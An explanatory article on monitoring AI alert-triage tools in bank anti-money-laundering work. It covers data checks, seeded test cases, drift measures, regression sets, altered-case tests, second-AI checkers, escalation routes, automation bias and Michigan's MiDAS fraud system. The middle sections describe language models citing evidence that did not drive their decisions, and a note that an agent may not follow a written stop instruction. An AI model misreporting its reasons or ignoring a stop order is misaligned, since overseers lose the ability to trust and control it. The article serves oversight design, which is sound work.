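Every morning, the bank should compare the number of records each source system sent with the number that reached the tool. Suppose the payment system sent 1,204,300 transactions yesterday and the tool received 1,203,900. The missing 400 are only 0.03% of the total, so an engineer might ignore them. But if 380 of them are cash deposits from a branch that normally takes about 380 a day, the tool is receiving none of that branch's cash deposits. The bank therefore needs a separate comparison for each branch, product and channel.

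Monitoring can also miss transactions because of an account's age, as it did at Metro Bank. Because of an error in how data entered its monitoring system, the bank did not monitor transactions made on the day an account opened, or later ones until it updated the account record. FF News' *FCA Fines Metro Bank £16m for Financial Crime Failings* reports that the bank failed to monitor more than 60 million transactions adequately between 2016 and 2020. A daily count of monitored transactions from accounts less than a day old would have shown zero. Junior staff raised concerns about the data.

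Matching record counts can still hide a fault. If 500 transactions go missing and the system loads another 500 twice, the counts still match, so the bank should also compare transaction IDs and total value. It should also track how many records have blank fields. A transfer with no destination country still counts as a record, but a model that looks for risky destinations can't use it. The bank shouldn't exempt any source from these checks because people trust it, which was JPMorgan's mistake.

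This check works only for sources that are connected to the tool. If the bank launches a new payment product and nobody connects it, there is no feed to count. The CFTC required JPMorgan to have a consultant assess its controls for keeping a complete inventory of trading venues. Another bank could make a similar assessment each quarter by comparing the tool's list of sources with the finance department's list of products that earn revenue.

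A tool can also use complete data incorrectly. At Starling, the wrong setting affected how the system matched names, so a count of the names loaded might have looked normal.

### Seeding cases with known answers

A seeded case tests whether the tool still catches what it should. For sanctions screening, the bank can create a fictional customer with the name and birth date of a listed person and check whether an alert appears. Starling would probably have found its fault within weeks if it had run this test in 2017 with almost any name on the list, even though it screened its customers only once every 14 days.

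The bank should enter each seeded case in the source system, where a real customer's record would start. A case that goes directly into the model skips the data feed and will produce an alert even if the feed is broken. The bank also has to mark seeded cases so that investigators don't report a fictional person to the authorities and the cases don't end up in the model's training data. The tool must not be able to use this mark.

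Some seeded cases, such as an exact match with a sanctioned name, are so clear that a single miss should trigger an investigation. Others are harder, and the tool will sometimes miss them. Suppose a tool normally catches 95% of moderately difficult structuring cases, and the bank seeds 20 of these a week. An alarm set to sound at four or more misses in a week would sound falsely in about 2% of weeks. If the catch rate fell to 80%, the alarm would sound in 59% of weeks, so the bank would detect the drop in less than two weeks on average. The cases have to vary, because a trained model gives the same score to the same case every time, and the bank would learn no more from 20 copies than from one.

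Seeded cases reveal only the faults that someone thought to test for. A tester at Firm B would naturally have chosen a well-known bond that trades every day, and the model would have passed. Testers can find less obvious cases by asking the tool's builders which conditions must all be true before it raises an alert, then seeding a case that deserves an alert but does not meet one of them. Investigators can also supply cases from recent police notices, so that the set includes crimes the tool did not learn from.

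### Watching alert volumes and scores

Counting alerts takes less work than any other check, but Starling did not do it. If a tool normally raises five alerts a week, a week with none should happen by chance less than 1% of the time, and two in a row almost never. The bank should count alerts separately for each product and type of risk. At Firm C, alerts about other trading kept arriving, which may have falsely reassured the firm that its surveillance was complete.

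Scores can shift before the number of alerts changes much. A common measure of this is the population stability index, which compares the share of cases in each score band with the share in a reference period. For each band, the bank subtracts the old share from the new one and multiplies the result by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old. It then adds up the bands:

index = sum of (new share − old share) × ln(new share ÷ old share)

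| Score band | At launch | Now | Contribution |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Low | 70% | 60% | 0.0154 |
| Middle | 20% | 25% | 0.0112 |
| High | 10% | 15% | 0.0203 |
| Total | 100% | 100% | about 0.047 |

An index of zero means no change. Many teams treat 0.1 as the first alarm level, so they would take no action here, even though the high band has grown by half. If the bank scores 10,000 cases a month and investigates every case in the high band, its analysts now have 1,500 cases instead of 1,000.

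The index also does not account for the number of cases. With 10,000 cases in each period and three bands, chance alone would produce an average index of about 0.0004, so 0.047 is very strong evidence of a real change. With 100 cases in each period, the average from chance would be about 0.04, and the index would exceed 0.1 about one time in twelve. An alarm set at 0.1 can therefore miss real changes at a large bank and raise too many false alarms for a small team.

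The Dutch Banking Association recommends tracking the index for the model's inputs as well as its scores, with thresholds that each bank sets to suit its own data. It also suggests measuring a model's performance on many random subsets of the test data before launch. The spread of the results shows how much each performance measure varies when nothing is wrong, which helps the bank set limits for later monitoring. The bank should compare each month with a fixed reference period, because a slow drift may never produce a large change from one month to the next.

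A high index can have an innocent cause, such as Christmas shopping, so the Dutch banks treat it as a reason to investigate, not proof of a problem. A low index can also be misleading, because the data may stay the same while their meaning changes. For example, if launderers learn to imitate the cash deposits of ordinary restaurants, the scores could look the same as they did at launch while the tool misses more crime.

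### Counting how often reviewers overrule the tool

Analysts judge the tool's work every time they investigate an alert. In the parallel run described earlier, 140 of the 500 alerts the tool escalated, or 28%, were unjustified. If analysts normally reject that share each month, they would reject 170 or more out of 500 by chance less than 1% of the time.

The tool may have become worse, or the analysts may be judging alerts differently. A new team leader might want stronger evidence, or a new policy might have made some alerts pointless. The reasons analysts write down help separate these causes. If 25 of the extra rejections concern customers of the same payroll company, someone should examine that company's data before retraining the model.

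A falling rejection rate can be a worse sign than a rising one. Suppose the number of alerts analysts reject drops from 140 to 90, while the typical time they spend on each alert falls from 20 minutes to 8. The tool may have improved, making its alerts easier to confirm, or the analysts may have stopped questioning it. To find out, the bank can have adjudicators re-examine some of the accepted alerts.

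This check comes later than the others because an investigation can take weeks. It also covers only the cases that people see.

### Sampling closed cases and calculating the delay

A bank can directly measure what the tool is missing only by reviewing a random sample of closed cases. This is slow, and the bank can calculate the likely delay in advance.

In the parallel run, the tool closed 9,500 alerts, an estimated 66 of them wrongly. If the workload is the same each month after launch and adjudicators read a random 5% of the closures (475 files), a normal month's sample will contain about 3.3 wrong closures on average (66 × 0.05). The number will vary by chance from month to month, so the bank needs an alarm level that normal months rarely reach.

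If the number of misses follows a Poisson distribution, the standard model for counts of rare events, a normal month will contain eight or more misses about 2% of the time. An alarm set at eight would therefore give a false alarm about once every four years. If the tool's miss rate doubled, the average sample would contain 6.6 misses, but the chance of finding eight or more would rise to only about 34% a month. The bank would take about three months on average to notice (1 ÷ 0.34), with an 8% chance of still not having noticed after six.

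During those three months, the tool would wrongly close about 200 more alerts than usual. The bank can shorten the delay by accepting more false alarms or reading more files.

| Files read each month | Alarm at | Months with a false alarm | Chance of catching a doubled miss rate each month | Average delay |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 475 | 8 misses | 2% | 34% | 2.9 months |
| 475 | 6 misses | 12% | 65% | 1.5 months |
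| 950 | 13 misses | 2% | 56% | 1.8 months |

At 20 minutes a file, the larger sample would take about 317 hours a month to review instead of 158. Lowering the alarm threshold to six is probably the better choice for most banks. It would cause about one false alarm every nine months, and the bank can check each alarm by reading a few hundred more files.

Smaller changes take much longer to detect. If the miss rate rises by half instead of doubling, the alarm at eight has only a 13% chance of sounding each month, and the average delay is nearly eight months. Adding up several months of results helps detect these smaller changes, because the random variation partly cancels out. The bank should also record the type of each missed case. Four misses in one month are too few to trigger either alarm, but they should trigger one if they all involve the same foreign bank.

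A firm that checks for missed cases also needs to decide how many are too many. Legal 500's *Record Penalty Against Bank Of America Demonstrates That Core AML Violations Remain* (2026) explains that the bank's own validation reports repeatedly showed reportable activity below its alert thresholds, yet for most of the period the bank had no objective limit for missed cases. In 2021 it recalibrated the system, reducing the risk weights overall, and described the aim as "case load reduction". When the bank eventually lowered its thresholds, it expected to need about 750 more staff.

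The sample should include every kind of automatic decision. According to Crowley and Priamursky, Bank of America's system released a payment if it matched one an analyst had previously cleared, so a single wrong clearance could let matching payments through indefinitely. A bank with a similar feature could give each clearance an expiry date and check a sample of the payments released this way.

Even a perfect sample of closed alerts leaves out customers who never had an alert. The bank needs the samples of unflagged customers described earlier to check for these. It can also track what share of its cases begin with a police request or a tip from another bank. Legal 500 considers a high share a warning that the bank's own monitoring is deficient, but this measure only shows misses that people outside the bank have already found.

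### When the model or its instructions change

A tool that uses a language model can change suddenly even when the data stays the same. The vendor may replace the model, or someone at the bank may edit the prompt, the written instructions that the model receives with each case. For example, if an administrator adds "keep summaries under 150 words", the summaries may become easier to read, but some may no longer mention who owns the company. The bank should therefore treat even an edit that seems stylistic as a new version of the tool.

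The main safeguard is a regression set, a fixed group of cases with agreed answers that the bank runs again after every change. It might contain 300 cases that cover each main type of risk and include some with missing documents. The bank should run the set before a new version goes live, and every week in case the vendor has changed something without notice. The contract should guarantee notice of new versions and access to the old one while the bank tests.

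A language model can give different answers to the same case on different runs, so the bank first needs to know how much the answers vary when the tool has not changed. Suppose two runs of the same version typically differ on about 6 of the 300 decisions. If the tool has not changed, the chance that the latest run differs from the reference run on 13 or more decisions is less than 1%. If that happens, the bank should ask the vendor what has changed, even if the new answers look better.

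Someone also has to compare the changed answers with the answer key. A new version might correct 15 old mistakes and introduce 9 new ones. If 7 of the new ones are missed alerts about charities, the bank should not switch to that version until it has a remedy for them, even though it makes fewer mistakes overall.

Retraining a model creates a new version of it. The Dutch Banking Association distinguishes scheduled retraining from retraining after a drop in performance, and recommends a full redesign if retraining doesn't restore performance. It considers fully automatic retraining rarely practical, because the outcomes of recent cases arrive late and a retrained model may no longer cover every risk. Changes to other systems can also affect a model. For instance, a new format for payment messages could remove the field the model relies on most. The FCA asks whether firms run regression tests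 when they make such changes.

A regression set becomes outdated because it covers only the crimes people knew about when they built it. Staff who keep editing a prompt until all 300 cases pass may also produce a tool that does better on those cases but not on others. The bank should add new cases every quarter, report results for old and new cases separately, and set aside some cases to use only once.

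### Altering one fact to see whether the answer changes

A model can give the right answer for the wrong reason. In the restaurant example, a language model might close the alert and cite the till records from the street festival, even though it would have closed the alert without them. To check whether the records affected the decision, a tester changes one fact in the file and runs the case again.

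| Change to the restaurant's file | Expected result | What a failure suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the till records | The tool escalates or asks for the records | It did not rely on the evidence it cited |
| Reduce the takings in the till records to €4,000 | The tool escalates | It did not compare the takings with the deposit |
| Add a transfer the next day to an unrelated company | The tool escalates | It overlooked what happened to the money |
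| List the same transactions in a different order | No change | Its answer depends on irrelevant details |

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* builds such tests into a system for sorting alerts. The system retrieves and numbers evidence about the alert, such as bank policy, customer records, transactions and similar past cases. A language model then recommends dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert, and must cite the numbered items that support its reasons. A separate program rejects the answer if a cited item does not exist or an amount does not match the evidence.

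The system then makes two kinds of change. First, it looks for a small, plausible edit that should reverse the decision, such as removing a link to a high-risk counterparty, and uses a set of rules or a simple scoring model to check whether the edit should have that effect. Second, it removes an important piece of cited evidence and checks whether the language model stops citing it and adjusts its reasons or decision as expected.

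| System | Alerts with a valid edit that reverses the decision | Correct reaction when evidence is removed |
|---|---:|---:|
| Language model alone | 28% | 39% |
| With retrieved evidence | 41% | 57% |
| With retrieved evidence and altered-case checks | 58% | 76% |

Even the best version failed to react correctly to about a quarter of the removals. The language model alone did much worse, and only 62% of the items it cited were in the evidence, compared with 98% for the full system. An investigator who reads a language model's confident explanation therefore has limited reason to believe that the cited facts produced the decision.

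The exact percentages are less trustworthy than the method. The researchers used artificial data, mainly 20,000 alerts generated from a statistical model of a Danish bank's records, and they do not name the language models. They planned to test whether irrelevant changes left the decision unchanged, but they report no result, and the section they cite for the test procedure is not in the paper. The comparison also favours the full system, because the researchers score it on altered cases, which it also uses to improve its answers.

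A bank can run a simpler version by hand. An experienced investigator could alter 50 cases in two ways each, write down the expected answers in advance and add the 100 resulting cases to the regression set. These tests show whether the tool responds to the facts in the file, but not whether an important fact was missing from the file or the original answer was wrong.

### Using a second AI as a checker

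People can read only a small share of closed cases, so some organisations may want a second AI to read all of them. This can make human review much more efficient. Suppose the second AI reads all 9,500 cases closed in a month and flags 80% of the 66 wrong closures and 2% of the correct ones. People would then review about 242 files, including about 53 wrong closures. A random sample of 242 files would contain, on average, fewer than two.

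This assumes that the checker does equally well on every kind of wrong closure. If the tool and the checker were trained on the same past reports, or use the same language model, they may miss the same cases. Suppose 40 of the 66 wrong closures involve a laundering method that neither recognises. The checker would then catch only 80% of the other 26, or about 21, and 45 would remain. Its monthly report would still look impressive because it would list only the 21 mistakes it caught.

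A checker's overall accuracy is a poor guide to how much it will help. Suppose the tool gets 40 of 200 adjudicated test cases wrong and the checker gets 20 wrong. The checker is 90% accurate, but if 16 of its errors are on cases the tool also got wrong, it catches only 24 of the tool's 40 mistakes, or 60%. The bank should therefore test the checker on cases that the tool is known to get wrong and that neither system's vendor has seen.

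Using a model from a different company for the checker can reduce the overlap. The checker should also read the original records instead of the tool's summary, since a summary that omits the next-day transfer will mislead both, and it should reach its own answer before seeing the tool's. A different type of check may help more than a different model. The program in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* that compares amounts with the evidence is simple, but a persuasive explanation cannot influence it.

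If a checker sends faulty answers back for correction, the bank should track how often it does so. If the tool needed a second attempt on 3% of cases at launch and now needs one on 10%, something has changed, even if the final answers all pass. People should also keep reading a random sample of cases where both systems agree, because comparing the systems can't reveal an error they share.

### A monitoring schedule

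The Dutch Banking Association recommends a written monitoring plan that names the people responsible and sets the dates, methods, measures and sample sizes in advance. It also recommends that routine reports cover unequal treatment of customers, so the indicators from the previous section belong in the plan. The schedule below is for the example bank, which has 10,000 alerts a month. Its thresholds are illustrative, and crossing any of them should trigger an investigation by someone with the authority to act.

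| Check | Frequency | Investigate if | Owner |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record counts, total value and blank fields, by source and branch | Daily | A source sends nothing, or any gap exceeds 0.1% | Head of data engineering |
| List of connected sources against the bank's products | Quarterly | Any product has no connection | Compliance operations manager |
| Seeded cases that the tool must catch | Daily | It misses one | Compliance testing lead |
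| Seeded cases of moderate difficulty, 20 a week for each main risk | Weekly | It misses four of one type | Compliance testing lead |
| Alert volume by product and type of risk | Daily | The count is one that chance would produce less than 1% of the time | Monitoring team leader |
| Stability index and size of the highest score band | Monthly | The index exceeds the bank's own limit, or the band changes by a fifth | Model owner |
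| Share of the tool's alerts that analysts reject, and time per alert | Monthly | The share rises or falls by five percentage points | Head of investigations |
| Random sample of 475 closed alerts | Monthly | It contains six misses, or three of the same type | Quality assurance manager |
| Regression set and altered cases, for language models | Weekly, and before any change | 13 of 300 decisions change, or a case that must pass fails | Compliance testing lead |
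| Second AI tested on the tool's known errors | Quarterly | It catches less than 60% | Quality assurance manager |

The quality assurance manager should not report to the person who built or bought the tool, because the sample of closed alerts is the check most likely to embarrass that person. A small organisation can combine several of these roles, but it should keep quality assurance separate.

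The monitoring can also fail without anyone noticing. A report of no missing records may mean that all the data arrived, or that the program counting missing records has stopped running. Once a quarter, someone should hold back a small batch of test records without warning the team and time how long an alarm takes to reach a person.

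## Sending cases and faults to people who can act on them

Suppose a reviewer reads an alert that the tool closed last week and finds that a restaurant's unexplained cash went straight to a company abroad. The bank may have to report the customer, and the tool may be closing other alerts of the same kind. An investigator can deal with the customer but usually has no power over the tool. The bank therefore needs one escalation route for suspicious cases and another for faults in the tool, and the reviewer should send this alert through both.

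### Two escalation routes

The table gives a possible design for each route. The deadlines are examples, and a bank should set its own deadlines that leave enough time for any report the law requires.

| | Suspicious case | Sign that the tool is failing |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | The tool escalates an alert, the case meets a fixed condition such as a possible sanctions match, or a reviewer disagrees with a closure | A monitoring alarm sounds, the tool misses a seeded case it must catch, or staff notice several similar mistakes |
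| Recipient | A named investigator who knows that type of risk | A duty officer who can restrict the tool or switch it off |
| Deadline | The same day if money may be about to leave, otherwise two working days | One hour if data or alerts are missing, otherwise one working day |
| Information supplied | The original records, the reason for the alert, earlier alerts about the customer and the legal deadline | The tool's version, recent changes, the types and number of cases affected, and three or four examples |
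| If nobody responds | The case goes to a deputy, then to the head of investigations, and stays open | The tool stops closing alerts of the affected type, and analysts review them instead |

A case must stay open until someone responds to it, because a system that closes overdue alerts would miss crimes when the bank is short of staff. If nobody responds to a reported fault, the bank should restrict the tool. An unnecessary restriction wastes some of the analysts' time, but an unaddressed fault can cause the tool to close alerts wrongly for months.

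The Dutch Banking Association wants the people who oversee a system to have controls that the system cannot override. For an agent, the control should be a switch that removes its access to the case records. A written instruction to stop is weaker, because the agent may misread or fail to follow it.

The example bank expects about 66 wrong closures a month, so one does not show that the tool is failing. Reviewers should log each one, and the duty officer should step in when the number logged exceeds a limit in the monitoring schedule. People who never use the tool can also report problems. The College of Policing's *Ongoing monitoring* (2025) tells British police forces to have a process for escalating complaints about an AI tool from inside and outside the force. In a bank, a call-centre worker who hears the same complaint from five customers should be able to report a fault directly.

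The duty officer also needs options short of switching everything off. One is to stop automatic closure for a single type of alert, such as foreign transfers. If these account for 1,500 of the 10,000 monthly alerts and each takes 15 minutes to review, this adds at most 375 hours of review a month. The officer could also go back to the previous version, or let the tool rank alerts but not close them. The College of Policing wants forces to work out in advance how stopping a tool would affect other systems. A bank might find that another model uses the closures to update customers' risk scores.

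Before the tool resumes, someone other than its owner should confirm that the fault is gone and that staff have rechecked the alerts the tool closed since it last passed a test.

### How much people should review

If a person spends 15 minutes checking each of the 10,000 decisions, the work takes 2,500 hours a month. At 130 working hours a month per person, the bank would need about 19 reviewers. Checking only the tool's 500 escalations and a random 5% of the 9,500 alerts it closed (475 files) takes about 244 hours a month, so the bank would need about two. Neither estimate includes full customer investigations, which take longer than 15 minutes.

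Compliance specialists disagree about how much checking is necessary. Lee (2025), in *Retrofitting AI Into Model Risk Management Is Key to Reg AI Adoption*, wants a person to be accountable for every alert and to check the tool's work before anyone dismisses or escalates the alert. He expects checking to become easier because the tool can cite a source for each point it makes. Holmes, who would check only the most important decisions, argues that a ten-point margin of error may be tolerable in an analysis of staff sentiment but not in classifying a whistleblower's complaint of retaliation. Both work for companies with a commercial interest in the subject. Lee is describing the early stages of adoption, so a bank could follow his advice in the first months and move towards Holmes's as evidence builds up.

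The table compares the options on the assumption that the bank can pick out 1,000 closures that are uncertain or would be serious if wrong, and that these include half of the 66 wrong closures.

| What people review | Files a month | Hours | Wrong closures among those files |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Every output | 10,000 | 2,500 | 66 |
| Escalations and the 1,000 selected closures | 1,500 | 375 | 33 |
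| Escalations and a random 5% of closures | 975 | 244 | about 3 |
| Escalations, the selected closures and a random 5% of the rest | 1,925 | 481 | about 35 |

Selecting cases finds more mistakes per hour, but only the random sample shows how many remain, so most banks should use both, as in the last row. Reviewing every case makes sense when there are few cases, when a single mistake could cause serious harm, or when the law requires a person to take part in each decision.

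### Why the tool's confidence cannot be the only trigger

Many tools attach a confidence figure to each answer, and a bank might send people only the cases with low figures. This can miss most of the mistakes even if the figures are perfectly accurate. Suppose a tool closes 8,000 alerts with 99.5% confidence and 1,500 with about 98.3%, and is right exactly that often. The first group contains 40 wrong closures (0.5% of 8,000) and the second about 26, so people who review only the second group miss 40 of about 66 mistakes.

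The figures are also likely to be least accurate where the bank most needs them, because missing data or well-disguised laundering can make a suspicious file look ordinary. When a language model reports that it is "95% confident", that may be only text it has generated, and a new version may have a different error rate when it gives the same figure.

The Dutch Banking Association describes statistical methods, such as conformal prediction, that measure the uncertainty of individual predictions and can reveal where the model had little training data. It considers them useful for diagnosis but not always practical in a large live system.

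The bank should therefore add triggers that do not depend on the tool's own assessment. A simple program can escalate every case with a missing document, a payment above a set amount or a link to a sanctioned country. It can also escalate cases where repeated runs of the tool give different answers. The random sample then covers cases that set off none of these triggers.

### Whether reviewers notice rare mistakes

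In the random sample of closures, about one file in 144 contains a wrong decision. A reviewer who reads four files an hour would come across one about every 36 hours of reading, or roughly once a week, and it is hard to stay alert for something so rare.

In *Rare items often missed in visual searches* (2005), Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools, such as hammers, in cluttered images, a task similar to screening baggage. The volunteers missed about 7% of the tools when half of the images contained one, and about 30% when only one image in a hundred did. Volunteers who rarely found a tool had become quicker to answer that there wasn't one.

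If the bank's reviewers also missed 30%, they would find about 2.3 of the 3.3 wrong closures in a typical month's sample, and the bank would estimate that the tool makes 46 wrong closures a month instead of 66. Reviewers would still miss 30% if they checked every closure. Compared with the 5% sample, checking every closure would find about 44 more wrong closures and take 2,256 more hours, or about 51 hours for each additional wrong closure found.

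Reading a bank file for 15 minutes is different from looking at an image for a few seconds, so the 30% is only a warning. Fleck and Mitroff (2007), in *Rare targets are rarely missed in correctable search*, found that most of the effect disappeared when volunteers could correct a hasty answer. Van Wert, Horowitz and Wolfe (2009) replied with *Even in correctable search, some types of rare targets are frequently missed*, which used more realistic baggage images. A bank should let reviewers reopen a decision but still measure how many errors they miss.

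### What happens when people see the tool's answer

The baggage volunteers had no machine advising them, but a reviewer who sees the tool's recommendation also faces automation bias. *Trusting the Tool* (2026) distinguishes errors of commission, in which people follow wrong advice, from errors of omission, in which they miss a problem that the tool did not flag. An analyst makes an error of commission by accepting a wrong closure, and an error of omission by never looking for the next-day transfer because the tool's summary leaves it out.

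Research on automation bias began long before language models. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review in which Parasuraman and Manzey examined studies from aviation, medicine and the military and attributed over-reliance mainly to how people divide their attention. If so, a reviewer with too many files will rely on the tool more, even if she is conscientious. Language models may make this worse because they write fluent explanations for their answers.

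*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2025) reports one of the first randomised trials of this problem with a language model. The researchers gave 44 doctors in Pakistan six written cases to diagnose, with advice from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, they inserted errors into the advice on three of the six cases. These doctors scored about 73% on average, compared with 85% for those who received unaltered advice. All the doctors had taken a course on using AI, so training alone did not protect them. The trial was small, but its conditions may have been easier than a bank's, because the advice contained errors in half of the altered group's cases, while a compliance reviewer may see an error in one case in 144.

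The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes a larger experiment in which 2,784 people did a labelling task with suggestions from an AI system. They were less likely to correct a wrong suggestion when correcting it took extra effort, or when they had a favourable attitude towards AI. Many compliance systems also make disagreeing take more effort, because an analyst can agree with one click but must write a paragraph to disagree.

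Explanations do not reliably solve the problem. In a randomised study by Jabbour and colleagues, described in *AI Consilium* (2026), systematically biased recommendations made clinicians less accurate, and visual explanations did not remove the effect. *Trusting the Tool* reports that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. Lee's citations are therefore more likely to help if each one opens the original bank record than if the analyst has to search three systems to check them.

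### When a person and a tool do worse together

Even if reviewers catch some mistakes, they may also overrule correct answers. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) examined the combined effect in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, a meta-analysis of 370 results from 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people working alone, but worse than either the people or the AI alone, whichever was better. This shortfall was small to moderate, about 0.23 standard deviations.

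Combining people and AI tended to beat either alone when people were better at the task, but adding a person tended to make the result worse when the AI was better. Combinations also did worse in tasks that involved a decision, as most alert work does, and better in tasks that involved creating something, such as text.

Trials in medicine show a similar pattern. *AI Consilium* summarises a 2024 trial by Goh and colleagues in which access to GPT-4 did not significantly improve doctors' diagnostic reasoning, although GPT-4 did well alone. A 2026 trial by Everett and colleagues gave doctors the AI's opinion either before or after they formed their own. Doctors did better with either approach than with conventional resources, but neither approach clearly beat the AI alone.

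These averages come from many tasks, and the experiments used earlier AI systems, so they don't show whether a particular bank's reviewers help. The bank can find out by comparing the tool's decisions with the final decisions on adjudicated cases. Suppose reviewers correct 40 of the tool's mistakes in a quarter but also overturn 55 correct decisions. The review may still be worthwhile if the 40 were missed launderers and the 55 were harmless alerts that now need investigation. But if the 55 were alerts that the reviewers wrongly closed, the bank would have been better off without the review.

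### What human involvement achieved in Michigan

The best-known government case is the Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS), which Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency launched in October 2013 to look for fraud by people claiming unemployment benefit. When records did not match, MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire. If the claimant did not answer within 10 days online or 14 days by post, the system recorded deliberate fraud. It did the same for certain multiple-choice answers, even if the claimant indicated that the mistake was unintentional. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan's *Opinion and Order Denying Motions* notes that MiDAS followed fixed "logic trees" and was not programmed to determine intent.

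Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency demanded repayment plus a penalty of up to four times the amount, then took tax refunds and wages. *Case Over the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's Faulty Automated System Finally Settled* (Carr, 2024) reports that some people lost their homes or went bankrupt. A court approved a $20 million settlement for about 3,000 people in January 2024.

Accounts of MiDAS give several error rates, which measure different things. Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) reports a 92% error rate, based on the state auditor's February 2016 review, in which only 8% of appealed fraud findings were upheld. People who appeal are more likely than others to have a good case, so this rate cannot be applied to all fraud findings.

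Michigan Public's *State review* (2016) attributes the more famous figure, 93%, to a later review of some of the 53,633 cases that the system had flagged. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at 'false' unemployment claims* (2017) reports that the state found no fraud in 20,965 of the 22,427 cases in that review. The review covered fewer than half of the flagged cases, but Carr presents 93% as the error rate of the whole system.

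The agency later reviewed the rest. *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, 2017) gives the final results and covers cases without an appeal.

| How the agency first decided the case | Cases reviewed | Fraud findings reversed |
|---|---:|---:|
| By computer alone | 40,195 | 85% |
| Started by computer, then referred to an investigator | 22,589 | 44% |
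| Both (calculated) | 62,784 | about 70% |

The lower rate in the second row doesn't prove that investigators prevented errors, because the agency did not assign cases at random, and the ones it referred to investigators may have had stronger evidence from the start. Some claimants also still owed money after a reversal. In most of the reversed cases, people had received benefits they were not entitled to but had not intended fraud.

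Even if investigators account for the whole difference, the agency later withdrew 44% of the fraud findings they handled. In an earlier announcement, *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the agency said these cases had involved staff and contact with the claimant. But the court found that staff could make the decisions using the same logic trees as the computer. An investigator who followed them would also record fraud when claimants didn't answer a questionnaire they had never seen.

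The agency had reversed 6,872 (47.5%) of the 14,454 cases with staff involvement that it had reviewed, according to *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017). In 72% of those reversals, the agency had originally averaged a person's wages over a whole quarter, so someone who worked in January and claimed benefits in March could appear to have earned wages while claiming. Without those cases, the reversal rate would have been about 20%. Investigators could not correct this error case by case as long as they had to follow the averaging rule, so they needed a way to get the rule changed.

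Several people in the agency had noticed problems. The court's *Opinion and Order on Motions for Summary Judgment* describes testimony from Stephen Geskey, a lawyer who led the policy unit, that he had recommended against the logic trees for fraud and that his advice "went unheeded". The head of the unit that collected overpayments had no power to stop collections. When claimants phoned her unit about a fraud finding, staff told them to hang up and call customer service, because the agency did not transfer calls between its toll-free numbers. The director had the authority to change the system. Employees warned her that MiDAS was finding fraud too often, and around August 2015, after it had been running for about 22 months, she ordered staff to switch off automatic fraud decisions.

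These accounts come from a lawsuit that had not yet gone to trial. An appeals court ruled in favour of the agency's supervisors in 2023, which does not change the 44% figure. The court ruled this way because the claimants had not shown that the procedures violated clearly established law, according to Justia's summary of *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023).

### Can oversight rules protect bad tools?

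Michigan later banned fraud findings based only on discrepancies a computer had identified. Ben Green (2022) argues that rules like this can do harm. In *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, he examined 41 policies and found that they rely on people to oversee algorithms, which the evidence suggests people do badly. He also argues that the promise of oversight makes it easier for an agency to adopt a faulty tool, and to blame the front-line employee when it goes wrong.

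Green wants an agency to show, before it uses a tool, that the tool is appropriate for the decision and that the proposed human oversight works, with evidence open to public review. An agency that cannot show both should not use the tool. He does not conclude that agencies should remove the people. Green writes about government, but a bank could also cite "human in the loop" to justify buying a tool it has barely tested.

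One reply is that people are there to do more than catch errors. Crootof, Kaminski and Price (2023), in *Humans in the Loop*, describe other roles, such as explaining a decision, treating the person affected with dignity and taking responsibility. A Michigan claimant might have benefited from speaking to someone with power over her case, even if that person was no more accurate than the computer. But an agency has to design the job to include these roles and give people enough time for them.

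Another reply is that oversight fails under particular conditions, which organisations can change. Sterz, Baum and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that overseers need enough power over the system, access to the relevant information, control over their own actions and suitable intentions. Michigan's investigators and collectors lacked at least the necessary power over the system.

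Green is right that a legal requirement for human review is not evidence that the review works. His argument is strongest against relying on people to check individual outputs, which is what most of the experiments tested. It is weaker against relying on people who can stop a tool, since employees' warnings eventually led Michigan to switch off automatic decisions. A compliance team should therefore measure what share of errors its reviewers catch before counting on them as a safeguard.

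### Remedies and the evidence for them

The best-supported remedy for automation bias is to have people reach their own decision before they see the tool's. *To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar measures on 199 people who chose healthier ingredients for meals with the help of a simulated AI. The measures reduced over-reliance compared with just showing an explanation, but did not eliminate it, and people disliked the designs that helped them most. *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026) cites this result in discussing software for reviewing scientific literature, where a missed study can make the conclusion wrong, much as a missed transfer can in a bank.

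This remedy takes time because the analyst has to read the file without the tool's summary. A bank could use it only for serious cases and a random share of the others, as in the trial period, and record whether decisions improve after the analyst sees the tool's answer.

**Seeded cases for reviewers.** Adding known errors to the queue makes errors less rare. If the bank adds 25 known wrong closures to the monthly sample of 475, reviewers will meet an error about once in 18 files instead of once in 144, for just over six hours of extra work. *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (Wolfe, Horowitz and colleagues, 2007) provides some support. In its experiments, short practice sessions with many targets and immediate feedback helped people find rare targets afterwards, though several other remedies failed.

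Seeded cases also measure the share of mistakes that reviewers catch. If reviewers catch 20 of 25, the estimate is 80%, with a 95% interval from about 59% to 93%. After three months at the same rate (60 of 75), the interval narrows to about 69% to 88%. The bank should use copies of the tool's real mistakes with changed names and amounts, because reviewers soon learn to recognise cases that look invented. It should also count how often reviewers wrongly challenge correct closures, since people who expect more errors may start to see errors that aren't there.

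If managers allow 40 hours for the 475 sampled closures, reviewers have about five minutes per file, whatever the written procedure requires. Capping the number of files per person can prevent this. A minimum time per file is less useful, because a reviewer can leave the file open and do something else. There is also little direct evidence that minimum times improve compliance reviews.

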